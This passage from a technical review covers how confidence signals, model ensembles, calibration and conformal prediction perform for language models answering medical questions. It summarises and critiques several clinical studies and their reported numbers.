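3. If the set has reached a minimum size and the new prediction raises the divergence by more than a tolerance, leave it out and stop.
4. Average the predictions in the set.

With a minimum size of two and a tolerance of 0.04, MUSE would accept the two predictions of 95% and reject the one of 20%. A doctor would see 95% instead of 70%. This is an improvement if the third model was wrong, but MUSE cannot determine whether it was. Because MUSE starts with the most confident prediction, it can also favour an overconfident model. A conservative version also includes the entropy of the individual predictions in total uncertainty, and adds a prediction only if that total falls.

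### Learning whom to trust

A majority vote can do worse than the best model if weaker models outvote it. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program on labelled questions to estimate the probability that each model's answer is right. The program uses how similar the answers are, whether they form groups, how good the reasoning looks, and each model's stated confidence and past accuracy on similar questions, so it can learn to give a minority answer the highest probability.

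He tested it on questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Majority voting got 52.2% right on average, the best single model 55.6% and the learned combiner 60.3%. The combiner's Brier score was about 10% better than the best single model's. When the best single model was 80% to 90% confident, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 78% for the combiner. In a simpler version of the combiner, removing the measures of agreement lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, more than removing any other group of inputs.

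These results need replication because some details in the paper are inconsistent. Kallem reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which originally had only 817. He also describes a case in which two cautious models were in the minority, which is impossible with three models. Even if the gains are real, the combiner needs labelled questions, about three times as much computation as a single model, and retraining whenever one of the models changes.

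Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a method that takes less computation and needs no labels. A second model processes the first model's answer and computes the probability of each token, without generating another answer. For example, if the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, the second model may assign "1942" a low probability. The signal is the answer's perplexity under the second model.

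On general exam questions, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the first model's own perplexity sometimes worked better. The method needs token probabilities from the second model but not from the first. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers gave a higher AUROC but took much more computation.

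### Uncertainty within a model and between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine self-consistency with consensus. They draw $n$ answers, $r_1, \dots, r_n$, from the model they want to judge and $n$ answers from each of $m$ comparison models. Let $r_j^{(i)}$ be answer $j$ from comparison model $i$, and let $s$ be the similarity in meaning of two answers, which is 1 if they mean the same. The uncertainty within the model is the average dissimilarity of its own answers:

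$$U_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

Total uncertainty compares its answers with those of the comparison models:

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\bigl(r_k, r_j^{(i)}\bigr)$$

The difference is the uncertainty between models:

$$U_{\text{between}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{within}}$$

Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" every time, so its uncertainty within the model is 0. One of four comparison models also says pneumonia, and the other three say "a blood clot in the lung", which has a similarity of 0.6 to pneumonia. The average similarity across models is (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.7, so total uncertainty is 0.3, all of it between models, and self-consistency alone would have missed it. If instead the model's own answers had an average similarity of 0.7, the same total of 0.3 would come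 entirely from within the model.

The team calls the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A doctor should not use these labels to decide what to do next. A model's answers can vary because it lacks knowledge, and several models can disagree because the patient's record is ambiguous.

To make the comparison fair, the team used ten answers per question for each method. Self-consistency used ten from one model, and total uncertainty used two from each of five models. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different companies. They answered 100 questions or prompts from each of ten tasks, including trivia, mathematics, translation and summarising, and a larger model judged whether the answers were right.

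Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents), 0.14 on CoQA (questions within a conversation) and 0.13 on translation. Over all tasks together, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. The gain on HotpotQA is the best supported because the models made many errors there. On CoQA, each model made only three to seven errors, too few for a precise AUROC.

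Disagreement between models was most useful where self-consistency failed. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones still drew more disagreement from other models than the right ones. On short factual questions, the method also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two commercial models that are now old.

AUROC rose on average but fell in about one in six combinations of model and task. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on five of the ten tasks, including school mathematics, where its AUROC dropped from 0.727 to 0.626. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on that task, so when the others disagreed with it, they were often the ones that were wrong. Gains were also smaller on some tasks where several different answers can be right. The method should suit diagnosis when a patient has one disease with a standard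 name, but none of the ten tasks was medical.

### Tests on clinical data

Combining models often improves clinical answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), five models together were more likely than any one of them to include the correct diagnosis in their top five. Their combined first choice was about as accurate as the best single model's. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* (2026) had models grade the severity of complications after liver surgery. A majority vote across all models was right 79.4% of the time, the highest accuracy in the study. These results measure how accurate the combined answers are, but a confidence signal also has to indicate which of them are wrong.

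Kruse and colleagues tested MUSE on hospital records with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models predicted whether patients would stay at least three days, stay at least seven days or die in hospital. The table compares the greedy version of MUSE with a plain average of the models' probabilities.

| Outcome | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, MUSE | ECE, plain average | ECE, MUSE |
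|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least 3 days | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Death in hospital | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

MUSE ranked patients slightly better, but an AUROC of about 0.60 is still poor. The paper concludes that MUSE improves calibration over simple ways of combining models. However, the plain average had a lower ECE for all three outcomes, with a negligible difference for deaths.

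The results also depended on which models were included. For heart attacks in a second set of records, the best pair of models had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the best single model and 0.61 for all four together. A hospital would need labelled cases to find the best pair. For high blood lipids, MUSE had an AUROC of 0.33, which was worse than each of the four models and worse than chance.

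Siam and colleagues tested agreement between GPT-4 and a Claude model by asking both whether each of a set of chest X-rays showed any of 13 listed findings. Both models are old, and they call the Claude model both Claude 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper. In one setting the models saw only the images, and in the other they also received clinical notes.

| | Images only | Images and notes |
|---|---|---|
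| Cases | 234 | 50 |
| GPT-4 correct | 62.8% | 84% |
| Claude correct | 76.9% | 76% |
| No consensus | 64 cases | 4 cases |
| Consensus correct | 132 of 170 (77.6%) | 42 of 46 (91.3%) |

With images only, consensus was hardly more accurate than Claude alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The counts imply that Claude was also right on 48 of the 64 cases without consensus (75%). Agreement with GPT-4 therefore barely predicts whether Claude is right (AUROC about 0.51). Always answering "no" would have been right 84% of the time, because 196 of the 234 cases had none of the findings.

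The 91.3% is not good evidence for consensus either. The team had no real notes for these X-rays, so it generated them from the correct labels, with a phrase for each finding that was present or absent. The models could therefore read the answer in the notes. The paper also reports inconsistent numbers, with Claude right in only 38 of the 50 cases but both models right in 42. If the 38 is correct, consensus was right in at most 38 of 46 cases, or 83%.

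Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from many more models in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*. They gave 169 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models answered without looking anything up, their most common answer was right on 153 questions, five more than the best single model got right. The median share of models choosing the most common answer was 88% when it was right and 56% when it was wrong.

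The analysis left out the fifth option of 65 questions, which probably made a few correct majorities look wrong and smaller than they were. On the 104 questions that had only four options, the majority's median vote share was 85% when it was right and 58% when it was wrong, so vote share still separated right answers from wrong ones well. But on one of the 169 questions, at least 80% of the models chose the same wrong answer.

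## Whether valid confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Temperature scaling can make a model's percentages accurate on average, and conformal prediction can give its prediction sets the promised coverage. Neither guarantees good discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A doctor needs good discrimination to tell whether one answer is more likely to be right than the previous one.

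### Two kinds of validity on the same questions

In November 2026, Mariya applied both methods to 2,816 English medical exam questions and 4,927 Arabic ones. The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, each have about 7 billion parameters and ran in 4-bit precision, which compresses the parameters to save memory.

To test calibration, Mariya fitted one temperature on a random half of each question set and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half, repeating this 20 times. To test coverage, Mariya fitted a temperature on a quarter of the questions, chose the cutoff on another quarter, and counted how often the prediction sets contained the correct answer on the remaining half. Mariya repeated the coverage test on 100 random splits for each of 24 settings: two models, two languages, three coverage targets (80%, 90% and 95%), and with or without the temperature.

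| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| ECE before correction | 0.388 | 0.487 | 0.244 | 0.308 |
| ECE after correction | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| Share of options in a 90% set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Sets that list every option | 25% | 40% | 55% | 67% |
| Error rate, all questions | 44% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
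| Error rate, most confident fifth | 10% | 35% | 45% | 54% |

Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the ECE, and the prediction sets' average coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. But only Qwen's confidence in its English answers would be of much use to a doctor. Jais got more than half of the Arabic questions wrong even among the fifth on which it was most confident. Corrected ECE is also a poor guide to which column is best. Qwen's English answers have the highest corrected ECE of the four, but also the highest AUROC and the smallest sets.

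The differences between the columns are weak evidence about the effect of language because the two question sets also differ in other ways. They come from different exams, the largest subject is dentistry in the English set and anatomy in the Arabic one, and about a fifth of the Arabic questions have more than four options. Jais also chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, although C was right for only 24%. Counting only Latin letters halved that share but left the AUROC almost unchanged, so the preference for C does not fully explain the weak result. Larger current models would probably do better on every row of the table, but their confidence could still be valid without separating right answers from wrong ones, for the same reason.

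### Why both results hold

Mariya measured AUROC using the gap between each question's two highest log-scores. Dividing every log-score by 8.7, the average temperature for Qwen in English, also divides every gap by 8.7. The questions stay in the same order, so this AUROC cannot change, no matter how much the ECE falls.

The temperature lowered the ECE by moving confidence towards the model's average accuracy. In one of the random splits, 98% of Jais's Arabic answers ended up in two bins. One bin had an average confidence of 27% and an accuracy of 24%, and the other had an average confidence of 33% and an accuracy of 35%. Confidence was close to accuracy in both bins, but a doctor who saw 27% on one answer and 33% on the next would have little reason to treat them differently.

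Qwen's English answers covered a much wider range. The 169 most confident of its 1,408 answers had an average confidence of 83%, and 92% of them were correct. The three least confident bins had average confidence between 29% and 45%, but their accuracies were all between 32% and 37%. Qwen's confidence therefore distinguished a group of easy questions but hardly ranked the hardest third.

Coverage at the promised rate is even weaker evidence about a model. With random splits, the proof guarantees coverage for any model, so the 24 successes only confirm that the code works. The size of the sets is more informative. A program that ignored the question and included each option with 90% probability would also reach 90% coverage, and its sets would contain 90% of the options on average. Jais's sets in Arabic contained almost as many, at 89%.

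A doctor also cannot assume that a short list is right 90% of the time. With the corrected probabilities and a 90% target, Qwen's one-option sets were correct 87% of the time in English and 78% of the time in Arabic. The target is an average over all sets, and a set that lists every option always contains the right answer, so shorter sets can miss more than 10% of the time while the average stays at 90%.

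Other tests also found that better calibration does not always make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on 1,552 questions from the Spanish residency exam. One of them, MedGemma-27B, is a version of another, Gemma-3-27B, with further training on medical material. MedGemma's ECE was 0.026 lower because it was generally less confident. Its AUROC differed by only 0.002, and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower. A hospital that chose MedGemma for its better calibration would have received more wrong answers and been no better able to spot them.

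A signal can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* compared many signals on questions about clinical images. The probability of the answer's label was among the best signals for ranking answers on 11 of 12 models, but it was among the worst calibrated on several of them. The paper recommends using a signal that ranks well to decide when a model should abstain, and a well-calibrated one to show to clinicians. With some labelled cases, a hospital could use one signal for both purposes by applying Platt scaling to the signal that ranks well. This would correct the percentages and keep the order, whereas poor ranking has no equally simple fix.

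Which of two models is better can depend on the measure. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a test on blistering diseases of the mouth, Gemini was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083 compared with 0.251 for Claude. But Claude had the better Brier score, which also rewards a model for telling cases apart.

### Asking the model

In most tests, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all now old. The 1,965 questions were 655 from medical licensing exams in five specialties and two GPT-4 rephrasings of each. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among the four options.

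The models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The widest gaps were 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B and 5.4 for GPT-4o, while Qwen2-7B was about two points more confident when wrong. Omar and colleagues do not report AUROC. If GPT-4o's percentages follow a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, their averages of 64.4% and 59.0%, with standard deviations of 16 and 14 points, imply an AUROC of about 0.60. Weaker models also tended to state higher confidence, with a correlation of −0.40 between confidence and accuracy across models.

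The way researchers ask a model for its confidence also affects the rating it gives. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 63% in this test, although 74% of its answers were right. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked it for a single rating from 0 to 100, it nearly always gave more than 80.

Newer models' stated confidence is better calibrated, but it may still not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Boie and colleagues showed each of their six models its own answer and asked how certain it was. They averaged the ECEs over 20 specialties, with 100 questions in each, but did not report AUROC, which measures this separation.

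The missing AUROC matters because the published ECEs cannot show that the models' stated percentages were useful. GPT-5 was right 91.1% of the time, and its accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If it had stated 91.1% for every answer, its ECE in each specialty would have been the distance between 91.1% and its accuracy there. The average distance cannot exceed the standard deviation, so its average ECE would have been at most 0.043, compared with the 0.063 it actually had. The same calculation gives at most 0.047 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 0.060, and 0.033 for Gemini 2.5, against 0.094. All three models would therefore have scored better by stating a constant, which cannot separate any two answers. This does not prove that their percentages were useless, partly because chance inflates measured ECE when 100 answers are spread over many bins.

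Some models state almost the same confidence for every answer. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026), three older models checked X-rays of children's wrists for fractures. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 79% whether it was right or wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong (65%) than when it was right (56%).

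### Tokens, samples and evidence

Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probabilities do better on exam questions with listed options for all nine models they tested. For GPT-4o, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was a token probability that rounds to 100%. Above it, 98% of the answers were right, compared with 66% below it. The reported rates imply that about 72% of all answers were above the cutoff. The team chose the cutoff on the same questions, so these figures somewhat overstate how well it works. A signal can therefore sort answers well and still be useless to someone reading it, because safe and doubtful answers differed by only fractions of a percentage point. Token probabilities did much worse for two small models on exam questions from mainland China, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.59.

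When GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered questions about patient scenarios in their own words, without option letters, agreement among 15 samples usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. Its AUROC for diagnoses was 0.68 to 0.79 when a program measured how close the answers were in meaning, and 0.66 to 0.74 when GPT-4 counted the matching answers. The program's scores ranked answers better but were badly calibrated, because they bunched between 0.8 and 1.0. GPT-4's count was closer to a usable percentage. Almost every signal did worse on questions about treatment than on diagnosis.

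*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* combines a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers. Each model answers a case 20 times and rates its confidence each time. An answer's score is its share of the 20 replies multiplied by its average stated confidence. If 12 replies give one diagnosis with an average confidence of 80% and eight give another with an average of 90%, the first scores 0.6 × 80 = 48 and the second 0.4 × 90 = 36. The system returns the first diagnosis with a score of 48.

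On 94 multiple-choice cases, this hybrid score had an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.767 for GPT-5, 0.676 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.629 for GPT-4o. The improvement was large and clear for Gemini, whose first stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532. Claude's first stated confidence did slightly better than its hybrid score, at 0.706, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance. The team devised the score after seeing the data, so it needs a test on new cases.

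A different approach is to check the diagnosis against the patient's record. Ren and colleagues designed MedConf to do this in four steps:

1. The model makes a diagnosis from the information available.
2. A search program finds 15 passages about that disease in medical texts, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each marked by importance.
3. The model marks each symptom as supported by what the patient said, missing, or contradicted.
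4. The model states a confidence from 0 to 100 in light of these marks.

In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis. The fever fits the diagnosis, but the record lacks decisive signs, so its confidence is only 30.

They compared MedConf with 27 other methods on the 583 cases described earlier, which they revealed in stages. MedConf had the highest AUROC for both models on all three datasets, from 0.672 to 0.796. Both the symptom list and its importance marks contribute. When Llama-3.1 had to judge its confidence from the retrieved passages without first making the list, the AUROC on one dataset was 0.657, slightly below the 0.670 for simply asking the model. With the list but without the importance marks, it was 0.639. (The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper gives MedConf's own AUROC on this dataset as 0.722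 in one table and 0.772 in another.)

The team also used four of the signals to decide when a model should stop questioning a simulated patient and make a diagnosis. With MedConf, the model diagnosed 36% of the patients correctly after 18 utterances on average. Stated confidence led to the same accuracy but took 25 utterances. Accuracy was 30% after 18 utterances with agreement among samples, and 24% after five with token probabilities. A higher threshold would have made the model ask more questions when using token probabilities, so their poor result partly reflects overconfidence, which calibration can correct.

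### Where the rankings conflict

The table gives AUROCs from three of these studies. For Ren and colleagues it uses the best reported method of each kind.

| Test and model | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples | Hybrid or evidence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac: exam questions with options, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Ren: exam cases in free text, Llama-3.1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
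| Ren: doctor-patient dialogues, Llama-3.1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ren: exam cases in free text, GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | – | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ren: doctor-patient dialogues, GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | – | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Ultrasound cases, GPT-5 | 0.72 | – | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Ultrasound cases, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | – | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ultrasound cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | – | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With the same model, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on exam material, but worse on dialogues. Agreement among samples did better than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro and slightly worse for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The form of the answer is part of the explanation. The probability of a single option letter reflects the model's whole choice, whereas the token probabilities in a long disease name mostly reflect spelling. Ren and colleagues also point to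 missing information. An exam case eventually supplies what a reader needs, but a patient may not have mentioned the decisive symptom, and neither token probabilities nor agreement among samples is designed to detect that.

Signals that combine two sources did best in most rows, though their inventors also ran the tests. No single signal is a safe default. A hospital would have to compare several using its own model and its own kind of case, and 94 cases would be too few to distinguish signals that perform similarly.

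Even a confidence signal with a high AUROC measures only how likely the answer is to be right, not whether the reasoning is sound. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had their four models explain why each wrong option was wrong. In 13% to 38% of the correct answers, the model rejected at least one option for a clinically unsound reason, and its confidence was no lower in those cases. A language model graded the explanations and sometimes misjudged them, so the true percentages may be smaller.

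### What calibration and coverage are for

Defenders of temperature scaling and conformal prediction can accept all of this, because neither method was meant to add information about a case. Mariya calls conformal prediction a trustworthy wrapper that does not make the model inside it more informative. On this view, Jais's long lists are the correct output. Before correction, Jais was about 62% confident in its Arabic answers, but only 31% of them were right. A reader who trusted the 62% would be misled, while one who saw 31% or a list of every option would know to look elsewhere.

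Calibration also determines whether the error rate above a confidence cutoff matches what the model's probabilities imply. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models, a new type of model that chooses from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option. The tests, run in October 2026, used 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. One model, JEV, gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%. Those probabilities averaged 98.2%, and 98.3% of the answers were right. Solar Decide's probabilities above the same cutoff averaged 97.9%, but only 89.2% of those answers were right. If a hospital accepted every answer above the cutoff, the error rate among accepted answers would be about six times as high with Solar Decide as with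 JEV.

The reply is a sound defence of the methods, but the original objection still holds. A low ECE or correct coverage is not evidence that a model's confidence will help anyone find its errors. Showing this requires an AUROC, or the error rate among the answers the system would actually give.

The value of good ranking depends on the penalty for an error. The formula for the treatment threshold applies here too, with the points lost for a wrong answer as the harm and the points won for a correct one as the benefit. The Spanish exam awards three points for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong one, so a candidate should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. The four models ranked their answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.80. But even among the tenth of answers each model was least sure of, 30% to 45% were right, which is above the threshold. Fernandez-de-Retana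 and colleagues found that leaving doubtful questions blank, based on each model's record in other years, did not raise the score on any of the eight exams. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a correct one won, the threshold would be 90%, and the same ranking would matter a great deal.

A better signal can raise discrimination without changing the model, as the hybrid score did for Gemini 3 Pro. This has limits, because when a model knows almost nothing about a subject, its confidence may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* trained two models to state their confidence about medical images and reached AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.884 on one benchmark. On another, where the models got only about 20% of the questions right, every method of obtaining stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51.

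The other option is to use a better model. The AUROCs of Freyer and colleagues' 13 decision models ranged from 0.766 to 0.901, and the highest is above every exam result in the table above. The questions are public, so some models may have been trained on them. JEV got 149 of the 1,273 questions wrong. If a doctor reviewed the 396 answers below the 90% cutoff, 134 of those errors would be among them and the other 15 would go unreviewed. GPT-6.1 Sol, an ordinary language model, got only 40 questions wrong without any review. But Freyer and colleagues did not collect confidence from the ordinary models, so their results would not help a doctor find those 40.

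## Whether validity holds for patient groups and new hospitals

Coverage and calibration are averages, and an average can hide a group of patients for whom the method often fails. Suppose that eight ninths of a hospital's patients have common diseases and one ninth have rare ones. If the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases but only 50% of those with rare ones, overall coverage is

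$$\frac{8}{9}\times 0.95 + \frac{1}{9}\times 0.50 = 0.90$$

A hospital's prediction sets can include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients overall, as promised, but for only half of those with a rare disease. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets always contain the correct answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. Calibration has the same weakness. If a model states 70% confidence for two equally large groups and is right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other, it is calibrated overall but underconfident for the first group and overconfident for the second.

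### Why no method can cover every patient

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible patient, whatever their age, symptoms and test results, unless its prediction sets are uselessly large. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a proof of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If the method predicts a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug, its range has to be infinitely wide on average to meet this guarantee.

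A similar argument applies to a list of diagnoses. Suppose the new patient's record is unique, as free-text records nearly always are, and that a second population differs from the real one only in that everyone with a record almost identical to this one has disease D. Such people are so rare that the calibration cases would almost certainly include none of them, so the method cannot distinguish the two populations. Because its guarantee of 90% coverage applies in both, it has to put D on this patient's list about 90% of the time. The same is true of every other disease, so the list contains about 90% of all diseases on average, and a program that ignored the patient and picked diseases at random could do as well.

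The proof does not apply if many patients have identical records, as can happen when a record consists of a few yes-or-no items. With enough data, statisticians can also get close to individual coverage by assuming that similar patients have similar chances of each disease. This assumption is often plausible, but the 90% coverage then depends on it.

A more modest goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients, however one defines the group. A hospital can achieve this by raising overall coverage to 99%. Even if the missed 1% of patients all belonged to one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. But lists with 99% coverage can be very long, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. A hospital therefore must choose in advance which groups to protect.

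### Coverage by specialty and type of question

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much confidence signals vary between medical specialties. They gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions from two datasets, covering 11 specialties. Their main signal was how much a model's answers varied when it answered the same question ten times. They also tested GPT-4.1, for which this signal had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology but 0.75 in gastroenterology. These two figures are imprecise because GPT-4.1 made only about 15 errors in each specialty. In speech-language pathology, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and GPT-4.1 got only 31% of the answers right. The ten open models got 27% to 35% right in that specialty, so the questions or the answer key may be at fault.

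One study tested prediction sets on three 70-billion-parameter models, using 870 questions from six common specialties. Each model answered every question 20 times, and an option's score was one minus its share of those answers. The target coverage was 90%, with 320 calibration questions per specialty.

| Model | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, diagnosis questions | Average set size, diagnosis questions | Range of coverage across specialties |
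|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 85.2% | 1.09 | 83% to 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 95.3% | 1.19 | 91% to 97% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 89.7% | 1.44 | 86% to 92% |

On diagnosis questions, Llama's lists missed the correct answer about three times as often as DeepSeek's, although both models had the same coverage target and mostly returned a single option. Testoni and Calixto attribute Llama's low coverage to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone cannot explain the result, because it does not lower coverage when the questions are exchangeable. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since a shortfall of 4.5 points over 870 questions is about four standard deviations. The calibration questions probably differed from the test questions, even though both came from the same dataset.

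The differences between specialties are less certain. With 145 questions per specialty, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so OpenBioLLM's 86% in infectious diseases could be due to chance. The paper also highlights this model's 86.7% on questions about definitions, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 15 such questions.

### How many calibration cases are enough

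Even if all patients were alike, a hospital's coverage would depend on which cases it happened to use for calibration. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) describes how much it varies. Replace each calibration score with its percentile among the scores of all future patients. If the cases are independent and no scores are tied, these percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cutoff is the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ calibration scores, and its percentile is the share of future patients whose correct diagnosis will be on the list. Coverage therefore has the same distribution as the $k$-th smallest of $m$ such random numbers, which is a Beta distribution:

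$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; m+1-k)$$

With 19 cases and a 90% target, $k$ is 18. The average coverage is 18/20, or 90%, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18 \times 2}{20^2 \times 21}} = 0.065$$

The table applies the same calculation to larger samples.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% |
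| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 199 | 2.1 points | 2% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | almost none |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually give coverage between 88% and 92%.

Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual guarantee does not fit how hospitals work. The guarantee averages over many calibration samples, while a hospital typically calibrates once and uses the same cutoff for every patient. If its sample was unlucky, all its patients get lists with low coverage. Because the guarantee holds for any sample size, a hospital could also wrongly conclude that a small sample is good enough.

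They demonstrated the problem on microscope images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. When each calibration set had ten images, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images per set, this shortfall disappeared. The Beta distribution predicts that 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of ten-image sets will give coverage below 85%, so the experiment mostly confirms the theory.

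The criticism is correct, but Kladny and colleagues overstate it when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful only if the set is very large. By the calculation above, a hospital with 99 cases can be 94% sure that its coverage is at least 85%. A hospital with 100 cases can be 98% sure of at least 90% coverage if it uses the 96th smallest score as its cutoff instead of the 91st. The higher cutoff raises average coverage to 95% but makes the lists longer. Quach and colleagues use the same kind of rule for free-text answers, and Kladny and colleagues say that their criticism does not generally apply to such methods.

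### Separate cutoffs

If a hospital is worried about a particular group, such as children, it can choose a cutoff for them using only calibration cases from that group. Coverage then holds within the group, provided that its new patients are exchangeable with its calibration cases. The hospital has to know which group a patient belongs to and have enough labelled cases from each. Dividing 200 cases equally among ten groups leaves 20 for each cutoff, and the standard deviation of coverage within each group is then more than six points. (The adaptive method for filtering claims in free text has a similar aim but does not require the hospital to name the groups.)

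The coverage guarantee is harder to extend to patients with rare diseases because nobody knows in advance who they are. A hospital can extend it with the class-conditional version of the method described earlier, which calibrates a separate cutoff for each diagnosis. At a 90% target, a disease with fewer than nine calibration cases has to go on every patient's list.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured the downside of this on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a few images. Each method had a coverage target of 90%.

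| Method | Average number of species on the list | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 1.57 | 421 |
| One cutoff, with scores adjusted for prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate cutoff for each species | 780 | 0 |

With one cutoff, the lists were short but usually left out the rare species. Separate cutoffs worked for every species, but a list of 780 is too long to be useful. The prevalence adjustment divides the model's probability for each label by how common that label is. For example, if the model gives flu a probability of 60% and 30% of patients have flu, the ratio is 2. If it gives a rare infection a probability of 3% and one patient in a thousand has it, the ratio is 30, so the infection goes on the list before flu. This method guarantees 90% coverage overall but not for each label. The user can also give some labels extra weight, as Ding and colleagues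 did for endangered plants and a hospital could do for dangerous diseases.

Another option is to choose a cutoff between the common one and the species' own. Going 99% of the way towards separate cutoffs reduced the average list from 780 species to 7.6. With fully separate cutoffs, a very rare species has a cutoff of 1, which puts it on every list. If the common cutoff is 0.85, the compromise is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.9985, so the species needs a probability of at least 0.15%. This excludes the hundreds of species to which the model gives a near-zero probability. The theory guarantees only 80% coverage for this compromise, but coverage in the tests was close to 90%.

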